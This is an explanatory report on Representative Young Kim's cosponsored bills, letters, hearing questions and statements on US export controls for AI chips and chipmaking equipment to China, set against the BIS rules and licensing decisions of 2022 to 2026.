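# Young Kim's bills, letters and statements on AI chip export controls to China

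## Young Kim's position in Congress and the chip controls at issue

Young Kim is a Republican member of the US House of Representatives from Southern California. Kim, who comes from South Korea, worked for 21 years on the staff of the politician Ed Royce, spent two years in the California Assembly and won a House seat in 2020. The biography from Kim's office lists seats on the Foreign Affairs and Financial Services committees and on the House select committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Kim joined the select committee in February 2025, according to the office's announcement, *Rep. Young Kim to Serve on Select Committee* (2025). Since 2023 Kim has also chaired the Foreign Affairs subcommittee that covers East Asia. It was called the Indo-Pacific subcommittee until the end of 2024 and is now called the East Asia and the Pacific subcommittee.

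Kim leaves Congress in January 2027. California voters approved new district boundaries in 2025 that put Kim in the same district as Ken Calvert, the longest-serving Republican in the state's House delegation. The Associated Press called the race for Calvert on 9 November 2026 (AP via ABC News, *Republican Ken Calvert wins reelection to U.S. House*, 2026). Kim conceded that night, when the state's count stood at 98,455 votes to 85,145, or 53.6% to 46.4% (MyNewsLA, *Kim Acknowledges Loss to Calvert in Congressional Race*, 2026).

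Young Kim is easy to confuse with Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat who is also active on chip exports to China. Insider NJ's *Kim Appointed to Serve on Congressional-Executive Commission on China* notes that he sat on the same select committee when he was in the House.

Young Kim has been in Congress throughout the American effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China. These chips are processors that train or run AI models and are powerful enough to fall under US export controls, which forbid sending certain goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

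### What the subcommittee chair can and cannot reach

A subcommittee chair can call hearings, question the officials who appear, and vote when the full committee takes up a bill, but has no role in granting licences. Kim's subcommittee also doesn't directly oversee the agency that grants them. According to a January 2025 release from Kim's office, the subcommittee's remit covers the US Agency for International Development, the State Department's under secretary for economic growth, energy and the environment, and the region covered by the department's East Asia bureau.

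The subcommittee on South and Central Asia has jurisdiction over BIS, according to Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Kamlager-Dove, Krishnamoorthi Introduce Legislation to Stop Trump's Illegal Pay-to-Play Scheme* (2025), a release from the panel's senior Democrat. The panel's hearing calendar supports this. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, chaired the panel when it called a June 2025 hearing on the BIS budget and "the AI Arms Race", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Subcommittee Hearing Notice* (2025). The panel also scheduled David Peters, the BIS official in charge of enforcement, to appear in February 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026).

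Kim therefore deals with chip export controls indirectly. The subcommittee covers a region that includes Taiwan, where TSMC makes chips designed by American firms, and Japan, whose companies make some of the machines used to manufacture chips. Kim can question BIS officials when they appear before the full committee. The select committee has a broader role, assessing the economic and security threats from China's ruling party and proposing responses.

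The full committee's chairman, Brian Mast of Florida, has stronger powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the main statute behind these controls. In November 2026 he used them to publish licence records that the government normally keeps confidential.

### How a chip control works

BIS sets a performance threshold, and chips above it need a licence to be shipped to China. Since 2023 the threshold has covered both a chip's total processing performance, a measure of how much calculation it can do, and its performance density, which relates that figure to the size of the chip. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the change was meant to catch chips that Nvidia, the leading American designer, had made for China to sit just below the earlier limit.

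The exporter then applies to BIS for a licence, and the outcome depends largely on the review standard. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the application unless the applicant can persuade it otherwise. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application against stated conditions without presuming an outcome. The government can therefore allow sales it had blocked by changing the review standard and leaving the performance limit as it is, as it did for the H200 in January 2026.

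Other controls apply to specific buyers. The Entity List names foreign companies and bodies to which exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses. It covers only the firms and subsidiaries it names, so a listed company may be able to avoid the controls by reorganising. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS never listed Honor, and that the firm could resume licensing foreign technology. Another rule extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, so the controls can also apply to foreign foundries.

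Two gaps in these controls come up repeatedly in the policy debate. One is remote access, meaning the use of chips in a data centre over the internet without owning or importing them. Controls on shipping a chip to China do not by themselves stop a Chinese company from renting the same chip elsewhere. The other is the redesign of chips to fall within the limits. After BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 in 2022, the company produced the A800 and H800 for China by cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. When BIS restricted those chips too in 2023, Nvidia announced the H20, a cut-down H100 with fewer cores but strong memory bandwidth, which suits it to running models that have already been trained.

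### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The table's entries up to August 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service. Later entries come from *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, and from the timeline in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS required licences to send certain advanced AI chips and related chipmaking equipment to China. |
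| October 2023 | BIS widened the performance test, which caught the A800 and H800. |
| December 2024 | BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, and added 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List. |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule set up worldwide licensing of advanced AI chips in three tiers of countries. |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China. |
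| May 2025 | The administration announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| July and August 2025 | The administration reversed the H20 ban, then approved sales on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds. |
| December 2025 | President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% charge. |
| January 2026 | BIS moved the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with a cap on volume. |

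The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious of these controls and the shortest-lived. It exempted 18 partner countries from licensing, gave most others an allowance of computing power for each company and country, and kept the presumption that licenses for China, Russia and North Korea would be denied. It was meant to stop Chinese firms from obtaining chips or cloud computing through third countries. Its planned limits on remote access ended when it was rescinded. BIS issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule in January 2025, the same month as the AI Diffusion Rule, to make foundries check who is really ordering advanced chips.

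The H20 and H200 decisions departed from earlier administrations' position that national security controls were not negotiable. Khawam describes the new approach as treating the controls as a flexible instrument of trade policy. The 15% arrangement also raised a legal problem. When it appeared, the Congressional Research Service pointed out to Congress that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a separate statute bars BIS from charging fees for licences. Kamlager-Dove called the arrangement illegal and warned of licences going "to the highest bidder".

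The 25% charge on the H200 is instead a tariff. The US government collects it when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China. Critics have questioned the legality of this charge as well.

Under the January 2026 rule, applicants had to show that exports would not reduce the chip capacity available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer had screening procedures, and that the chips had been independently tested in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The rule also limited shipments of each chip to half of its US sales. Khawam estimated that this would allow nearly 900,000 chips of H200 strength, about twice the expected Chinese output for 2026.

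### From approval to delivery

Few H200 chips reached China at first, even after the US permitted their export. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the Chinese government was as much of an obstacle as the US government. In August it allowed limited deliveries to Tencent and to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, under its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's US-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

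Sales then rose, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but she gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several big Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

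Two days later Mast published the licence records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon designates as Chinese military companies. The tables date from May and mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped", so the total measures what BIS was willing to allow and is weak evidence of how many chips China has. It is close to the volume Khawam thought the cap would permit, and BIS had reached it within about six months.

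There is some doubt about how carefully BIS examined the later applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

### The argument over selling

As the White House's AI and crypto czar, David Sacks made the administration's case for sales. He argued that it is better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips, which preserves American leverage, than to give China a reason to build its own chips. On this view, strict controls have already backfired, since Huawei and the chipmaker Cambricon gained market share while American companies lost revenue. Sales bring that revenue back, and the Treasury collects its 25%.

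Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a similar argument to members of Congress on 1 December 2026, after returning to the post that Kress had filled. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reported that Huang accepted that national security requires some limits but said a complete ban would push China to expand its domestic industry. Nvidia has a clear financial interest in the question, as Huang has estimated the Chinese AI market at $50 billion.

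Critics of chip exports to China, including Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, argue that the main things holding China back in AI are its shortage of advanced chips and its inability to make them at scale. Some Chinese researchers say similar things. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, and named the lack of computing power as the main constraint. If they are right, each shipment of chips to China eases the shortage that keeps the United States ahead.

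The critics also doubt the safeguards. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, point out that a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China, and that the most likely buyers have documented links to its military. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations would prohibit all AI chip exports to China because he believes no permissive policy can be both enforceable and safe. Critics can have a commercial interest too. Dario Amodei, who has compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", runs Anthropic, an AI developer that competes with the Chinese firms that want the chips.

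An important question is whether American sales would slow China's own chip industry, and Beijing's conduct weakens the administration's case that they would. China told its companies not to buy the H20 after Washington had cleared it, rationed the H200, and reportedly required companies to buy domestic chips alongside imports. Wei Shaojun, a Chinese semiconductor industry official, told state media that the purpose of importing "is to catch up better". A government that manages its imports this way is unlikely to become dependent on them. McGuire reads the refusals as a bargaining tactic, which would mean that Beijing badly wants American chips and is holding out for better ones. But the rationing has also kept the number of H200s on the mainland well below what critics feared when BIS changed the rule.

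Kim's party is divided on the issue. Mast, a Republican, leads a bill that would give Congress the power to block such sales, and Sacks endorsed a description of the bill as an assault on presidential authority. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead.

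## Bills and committee votes

Kim has supported limits on China's access to AI chips mainly by cosponsoring other members' bills and voting for them. The best-documented case is the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), which Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 7 April 2025. Kim cosponsored it and voted for it on the House floor in January 2026.

### Renting the chips that China may not buy

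The bill addresses the remote-access gap, which lets a Chinese developer train a model on chips rented in another country and download the result. FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours tight controls, endorsed the bill in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which states that entities controlled by the Chinese Communist Party have already trained and run models this way.

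The same endorsement goes too far in claiming that BIS has no authority to require a licence for such access. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS has not broadly regulated remote access in the past. In 2025, however, it warned cloud providers that giving access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence if the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in countries such as China. BIS therefore had some authority over how customers used rented chips, but no general power to regulate the rentals.

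The bill would provide that general power by amending the Export Control Reform Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network connection from somewhere other than where the item is. It adds remote access to the activities the Export Control Reform Act already covers, which are exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It makes this change throughout that law's provisions on licensing and penalties, and the change applies to both the company that provides the access and the customer.

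Access counts under the bill only if the commerce secretary determines that the use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Baker McKenzie takes this to mean that the law may leave many cloud services unaffected. The bill does not itself ban anything or require BIS to write a rule. The secretary would have to keep two committees, including Kim's Foreign Affairs Committee, informed of planned rules but would not need their approval.

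Kim must have become a cosponsor after the bill's introduction, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2683* (2025), the bill as introduced, names only Lawler and five other members, not including Kim. FDD Action, however, lists Kim as an original cosponsor. FastDemocracy's *Remote Access Security Act* lists Kim as a cosponsor and reports that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 51 votes to 0 on 9 April 2025, two days after its introduction.

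The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, with 39 members not voting, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The roll call in the Congressional Record (2026) lists Kim among the yeas, along with Ken Calvert, who defeated her ten months later. One of the 22 opponents was Keith Self, a Texas Republican whom BillTrack50 lists as a cosponsor. Cosponsorship therefore does not prove that a member voted for a bill, which matters for the committee votes below.

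The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee the next day. David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, leads the Senate version with Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. Baker McKenzie thought the Senate might pass the House bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending when the Commerce Department issued its own rule on remote access on 16 November 2026. Since Congress had not enacted the bill, the department had to base that rule on powers it already held. The bill would give such rules a firmer legal basis, but a later administration could still withdraw them, as the Trump administration did with the remote-access limits in the AI Diffusion Rule.

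### The chip bills of 2026

Four more bills on chips and chipmaking equipment came before the Foreign Affairs Committee between January and April 2026. Kim is a documented cosponsor of one of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act.

| Bill | Led by | Committee vote | Kim's sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) | Brian Mast | 42–2, with one voting present, 21 January | Original cosponsor |
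| Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) | Bill Huizenga | 42–0, 26 March | Not an original cosponsor |
| MATCH Act (H.R. 8170) | Michael Baumgartner | 36–8, 22 April | Not among the cosponsors listed after introduction |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (H.R. 6322) | Tom Kean | 43–1, 22 April | No cosponsorship found |

The January total comes from Roll Call (2026), the March one from Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*, and the two April ones from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The totals do not show how individual members voted, and no roll call showing Kim's vote on any of the four was found. Nobody opposed the Chip Security Act, so Kim either voted for it or did not cast a yes-or-no vote.

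#### Congressional review of licences

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 18 December 2025, the same month President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists Kim among six original cosponsors, all Republicans. This is Kim's most politically exposed cosponsorship because the bill targets a decision by a president of her own party.

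According to Khawam, the version the committee approved sorts chips into two groups by performance. For the lower group, which includes the H200 and AMD's MI325X, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a licence for China or another "country of concern". Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale. The department would also have to certify that the exports would not reduce the supply of chips to American customers.

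The department would have to refuse every licence for the upper group, which includes Nvidia's leading Blackwell chips, with no waiver. It would also have to refuse licences for any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reached even the lower group's processing thresholds. Nvidia's existing H200 could therefore be exported to China after review, but not a new chip with the same processing power. The purpose is to stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the limit, as it did with the H20.

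The committee's text would also cancel all existing licences to send covered chips to countries of concern. The department would then have to reject new applications until 14 days after the administration gave Congress a strategy for keeping the American lead in AI. The performance thresholds would stay fixed for at least 24 months after that. Any later change would need approval from several agencies, consultation with Congress and a finding that it would not harm national security.

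Other provisions would loosen controls. American cloud companies that met security and ownership standards could send chips to data centres in most other countries without some of the licences they now need, as long as they kept ownership and control of the chips. Khawam reads this as an attempt to keep partner countries using American technology rather than Chinese alternatives.

It is unclear how much power the 30-day review would give Congress. It copies the 1976 procedure for major arms sales, under which members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval. None has ultimately stopped a sale. The president can veto a resolution, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. However, the procedure makes sales public before they happen, and by informal practice senior committee members can raise objections before the formal notice arrives. In practice, the requirement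 to refuse exports of the most powerful chips would constrain the administration much more than the review of other chips.

Critics have also objected that the bill intrudes on the president's power over foreign affairs. Khawam finds this objection weak because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the executive controls exports only under laws that Congress passed. Congress set a precedent in the defence act for 1999, when it moved jurisdiction over commercial satellites from the Commerce Department to the State Department after concerns about technology reaching China.

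Shortly before the committee voted, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill in similar words within two days, and some of them described it as a Democratic project. The committee's Republicans still backed it overwhelmingly, since only two committee members voted no. Kim probably voted yes because she had cosponsored the bill, but Self's vote on the remote-access bill means this isn't certain.

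#### Tracking chips after export

Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to deal with smuggling. A licence covers the buyer named on it, and BIS has limited means of knowing where the chip goes afterwards. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips sent abroad, so that officials could check whether they had been diverted. The mechanism could be a location check built into the hardware or software, or periodic audits at the buyer's site.

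That flexibility is convenient for industry but also a weakness. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that a smuggler who expects a periodic audit can move the evidence before inspectors arrive, and argues for random or short-notice visits. Rehman, who writes as a layperson in law, also considers the one-year deadline far too long. The bill leaves the choice of method to the department, so the department's rules would determine how strict the system is.

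FDD Action (2026) lists seven members who joined Huizenga at the start, and Kim is not one of them.

#### Chipmaking equipment and the allies

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would restrict sales to China of the equipment and parts needed to make advanced chips, including those from companies in allied countries. The main foreign firms affected would be ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Allied governments would first have a period to align their own controls with American ones.

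Mast argued for the MATCH Act in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), saying that China cannot make its own advanced chips without these tools and probably will not be able to for years. If he is right, the equipment matters more in the long run than any single chip sale. That would also answer the worry that refusing to sell chips only pushes China to make its own.

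European governments object to the bill's method. At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of reporting by Politico. The Dutch government regards its export controls as a matter of national sovereignty. Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade commissioner, said allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed, and denied that European controls were leaking.

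Of the four bills, the MATCH Act is the most closely connected to Kim's subcommittee, which covers Japan, and Kim has asked about allied equipment controls. But FastDemocracy's *MATCH Act* lists twelve cosponsors after the bill's introduction on 2 April, not including Kim, and no record was found of Kim joining later. The committee vote was the least lopsided of the four, with eight members opposed, so the total gives little indication of how Kim voted.

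#### Rewards for informants

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would set up a programme at BIS to reward people who report breaches of export controls and protect them from retaliation. Smuggling needs the cooperation of brokers, shippers or company staff, some of whom may report it if the reward is large enough and their jobs are safe. The bill covers violations of the Export Control Reform Act generally, not only those involving chips.

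The committee approved it on 22 April in a session that dealt with 22 measures, most of them on export controls. Other measures would extend the time limit for prosecuting violations to ten years, raise civil penalties, speed up changes to the Entity List and put more BIS officers abroad. The committee's summary does not list Kim as the lead sponsor of any of the 22 measures or name her on any of the amendments. Kim chaired one of the committee's subcommittees, and the session was her best opportunity of the year to lead a bill on the subject.

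### The bills Kim led

Kim's own bills on trade in sensitive goods mostly concern allies. Kim led the KOALA Act and the ARMOR Act, which would ease defence trade with Australia and the partners in AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Unlike the chip bills, these would remove barriers to exports rather than add them, though sharing military technology more freely with allies can be part of a strategy against China.

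According to LegiPlex's *Authored & Sponsored Legislation*, Kim introduced the Strengthening Exports Against China Act (H.R. 10196) on 21 November 2024, and the House referred it to committee the same day. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended six weeks later. Its title suggests that it aimed to help American exporters compete with China, not to stop exports to China, so it is not good evidence that Kim led a bill on export controls.

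No bill led by Kim to control AI chips, chipmaking equipment or remote access was found in this Congress or the previous one. On other China issues, the House passed Kim's PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act in March 2023 and Uyghur Policy Act in September 2025. LegiPlex lists Kim as the primary sponsor of both.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

Chip bills have had trouble getting through Congress on their own, so their supporters have turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it has a good chance of becoming law. But negotiators can remove the measure before the final vote, as they did in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. The Senate had passed it, but the White House and Nvidia lobbied against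 it.

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried again in July 2026 by getting the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Supporters also wanted to add the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The Chinese government condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

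Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last major obstacle in Congress. He first signalled support for the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the defense bill, and only Scott's approval was still needed, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Negotiators were expected to release the text within days.

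The AI OVERWATCH Act would now bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which is weaker than the open-ended ban that Kim's committee approved in January. Congress would still have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls. It would require ASML and similar firms to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned that work. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

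Faisal also describes language in the package against Chinese firms' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Senator McCormick, who leads the Senate version of the remote-access bill that Kim cosponsored, backs that language. If the package passes in this form, the two chip measures that Kim cosponsored will both become law at least in part, through a bill that other members negotiated. The whistleblower bill is not one of the three in the agreement.

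Kim will still be in the House if the defence bill comes to a vote before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Because that vote would be on the whole package, including a year of military policy, it would show less about Kim's view of chip controls than the January vote on remote access did. Any of these bills that has not become law before the new Congress meets will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it without Kim.

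## Hearings, letters and public statements

Kim has led no bill on AI chips, so letters and hearings are better evidence of her own reasoning. Between 2021 and 2023 she signed at least four letters to the Biden administration's Commerce Department about technology exports to China. Another Republican's name comes first on all four, so they show which demands Kim endorsed but not which ones she devised.

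### Letters to the Commerce Department

The earliest letter came from the China Task Force, a group of House Republicans led by Michael McCaul of Texas. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *China Task Force Calls on Admin to Crack Down* lists Kim among the senders, and WisPolitics links to a copy filed under October 2021. Shortly after China reportedly tested a nuclear-capable hypersonic missile, the task force told Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, that American software and tools had probably helped China build it, and made ten recommendations.

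Several of the letter's requests concerned chipmaking. The members wanted BIS to restrict extreme ultraviolet and argon fluoride immersion lithography, two advanced methods of printing circuits onto silicon, along with the materials and software that an advanced Chinese factory would need. They wanted BIS to adopt a new licensing policy for SMIC, China's leading foundry, and apply it to every other Chinese foundry. They also asked for quarterly reports to Congress on licence decisions, the kind of information that Mast published in November 2026. The letter doesn't mention AI chips, but Kim and the other members asked for limits on chipmaking equipment a year before BIS imposed its October 2022 controls.

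Eight House Republicans, including Kim, asked Raimondo to put the state-owned train maker CRRC on the Entity List, along with companies such as the memory-chip maker YMTC (McCaul, Chabot and colleagues, 2022). CRRC bought Dynex, a British semiconductor firm, in 2008 and then built a factory in Shanghai modelled on Dynex's. The members warned that CRRC's semiconductors could help China develop railguns.

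In August 2023 Kim, McCaul, Senator Bill Hagerty of Tennessee and Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the select committee, signed a letter objecting to a possible working group with the Chinese government on semiconductor export controls (Office of Senator Hagerty, 2023). Bloomberg had reported that Raimondo's upcoming visit to Beijing might produce such a group. The letter said that export control policy towards China "should not be up for negotiation, period". It argued that Beijing had for years offered working groups as if they were concessions while keeping the policies that had led to the controls. The four wanted Raimondo to state before leaving that China should expect more controls. Their principle would also rule out the Trump administration's later use of chip controls as a tool of trade policy.

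The harshest demands came four weeks later, after reports that Huawei had developed a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. Kim was one of ten House Republicans in committee leadership posts who wrote to Alan Estevez, then head of BIS. According to the text from the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), they wanted BIS or the wider Commerce Department to:

- impose full blocking sanctions on Huawei and SMIC;
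- bar imports of SMIC chips, particularly those that put national security at risk;
- put both companies and all their subsidiaries on the Entity List, with controls that also reach foreign-made goods;
- refuse licences for anything going to Huawei, its subsidiaries and its former businesses, such as Honor;
- refuse licences for anything going to SMIC, and not only for items used to make chips below 14 nanometres;
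- revoke every existing licence for either company;
- pursue criminal charges against their executives.

The fourth demand would have closed the gap that Huawei opened by selling Honor in 2020. The case for the whole list rested on the signatories' inference that the phone's existence suggested a violation, because American technology is so common in chip production. But SMIC could have made the chip with equipment it bought before the rules tightened.

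### The January 2024 hearing

On 17 January 2024 Kim chaired a subcommittee hearing on emerging technologies in the Indo-Pacific. The witnesses were Thea Rozman Kendler, who oversaw export administration at BIS, and two State Department officials, Nathan Fick and C.S. Eliot Kang. Representative Andy Kim, who also sat on the subcommittee, questioned them.

Kim began her opening statement, published by her office, with China's use of technology as a military asset. She quoted Xi Jinping, who in 2013 called advanced science and technology "a national weapon in modern times," and pointed to military-civil fusion, the policy of using civilian innovation to serve the armed forces. She said successive administrations had concluded from this that the United States should degrade some Chinese capabilities.

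She then argued that the United States can't do this alone. It needs Japan, South Korea and Singapore as partners in research and manufacturing because they are among the ten countries with the most technological expertise. In her view, they have to keep shared technology away from China in return. Kim wanted allies to align their export controls, and cited the KOALA Act's easing of defence trade with Australia as an example of the cooperation that could follow.

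Kim's statement was about technology in general and did not mention AI chips. She named South Korea as a partner but did not mention the chip plants that its companies Samsung and SK Hynix run in China. Ami Bera, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, did bring up AI chips and praised the Biden administration's 2022 and 2023 chip controls as going further than those of any earlier administration.

Her questions were mainly about the Institute of Forensic Science, a police laboratory under China's Ministry of Public Security. The administration had removed it from the Entity List in November 2023. According to Kim, BIS had listed it for abusing Uyghurs through genetic research. She asked how officials had decided to remove it and whether they had made that decision before President Biden met Xi in San Francisco that month.

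In the House Foreign Affairs Committee transcript *Protecting Emerging Technologies for Peace and Stability in the Indo-Pacific* (2024), Kendler answered that the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments must agree unanimously to a removal. She offered to reply later about the timing. Kang was more direct and said the removal had brought better Chinese cooperation against fentanyl, part of a drug crisis killing more than 100,000 Americans a year. Kim responded that human rights "should not be a bargaining chip" to secure high-level meetings.

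This was the argument of the August 2023 letter applied to an actual trade. The officials thought a large enough benefit could justify lifting a restriction. Kim objected in principle and doubted the benefit. Later in the hearing she said the sheriff's department in Orange County, part of her district, was seeing more fentanyl, and asked what the US-Chinese working group on the drug had achieved. Kang replied that results could take time, just as advanced chips kept turning up in Chinese companies after the United States restricted their export, partly because of existing stocks. Kim's exchanges with the witnesses did not otherwise mention chips.

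Kim also asked Fick whether the United States had the diplomatic structures for working-level talks with partners on particular technologies. Fick pointed to the State Department's new technology offices and named cybersecurity training as one of the areas of closest cooperation.

#### A smaller club of allies

Kim closed with her most specific proposal, a return to "small groups of partners and allies" that would act together on export controls. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through a committee called CoCom. Kim described a simple bargain in which Washington guaranteed its allies' security and they helped deny strategic technology to the adversary. She said today's export control regimes include an adversary.

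The testimony partly supported this idea. Kendler said 39 economies had adopted similar controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, so governments can coordinate outside the older regimes. But she said some partners' laws may not provide for controls adopted outside those regimes. Kang added that some countries in the region lack basic trade-control laws and that many are less willing to cooperate because China is their largest trading partner.

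Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, warned that when the US government refuses to allow a sale, a foreign company can make it instead and grow as a result. Kim's small group would address that objection only where its members make nearly all of a product. Chipmaking equipment comes close, because the main suppliers are American, Japanese and Dutch.

### The foundry question in July 2026

Kim dealt with AI chips directly on 14 July 2026, when Kessler appeared before the full Foreign Affairs Committee to defend the BIS budget request. Kessler said in his prepared testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), that BIS was carrying out its mission "more strongly than ever". According to the political news service Legis1, he wanted an extra $215 million, which would bring the budget to $450 million and pay for more than 300 new enforcement officers.

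Kim asked how Chinese companies get AI chips made when they can't legally buy them. She said they "go straight to the source and hire companies like TSMC," using shell or front companies to hide it. Wang and LaMattina quoted the exchange in *US Lawmakers Press Trump Administration on AI Chip Exports to China*, a report for the broadcaster TaiwanPlus, and said that Kim had cited Huawei as her example.

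Huawei could not openly hire TSMC to make AI chips, because American controls also apply to foreign foundries, so another company placed the order. TSMC made the dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, for that company, and they ended up with Huawei for use in its Ascend AI processors. The arrangement came to light in 2024, when a TSMC-made chip turned up in Huawei hardware. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, identifies the front company as Sophgo in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026) and says Huawei obtained millions of dies this way in 2023 and 2024.

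The Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026) described the problem differently, as Chinese companies obtaining "U.S.-designed AI chips" through overseas foundry subsidiaries. Kim's own example does not fit that description, because Huawei designed the Ascend processors itself. Tighter limits on Nvidia's sales would therefore not have stopped it.

#### How the Foundry Due Diligence Rule works

BIS wrote the rule in response to the Huawei case. It requires a foundry to presume that a logic chip made with an advanced manufacturing process is a controlled AI chip unless certain checks show otherwise.

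One check is whether the customer is on BIS's list of approved chip designers or has been authorised through vetting. Another is the chip's transistor count. A powerful AI processor needs a very large number of transistors, so a low enough count in the finished product is evidence that the chip isn't one. Approved packaging companies, which turn dies into finished chips, can help establish the count, so the foundry doesn't have to rely on an unknown customer's claim. Foundries also send BIS quarterly reports.

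These checks determine a chip's classification, but whether it needs a licence also depends on its destination. The AI Diffusion Rule had required licences worldwide. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, foundries had reason to wonder which licence requirements still applied. On one reading, a foundry could presume that an order was for controlled AI chips and still ship them to an unvetted designer in Malaysia without a licence.

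#### Kessler's answer and the letters that followed

Kim had questioned whether BIS was enforcing the law, and Kessler answered by saying what it forbids. If a foundry supplied advanced AI chips to a front for a company from China or another country under a US arms embargo, he said, "that would absolutely be a violation". Front companies succeed because the foundry doesn't know who is behind the order. Under a ban on supplying them, BIS can punish a foundry after the chips have shipped, while a licence requirement forces checks beforehand.

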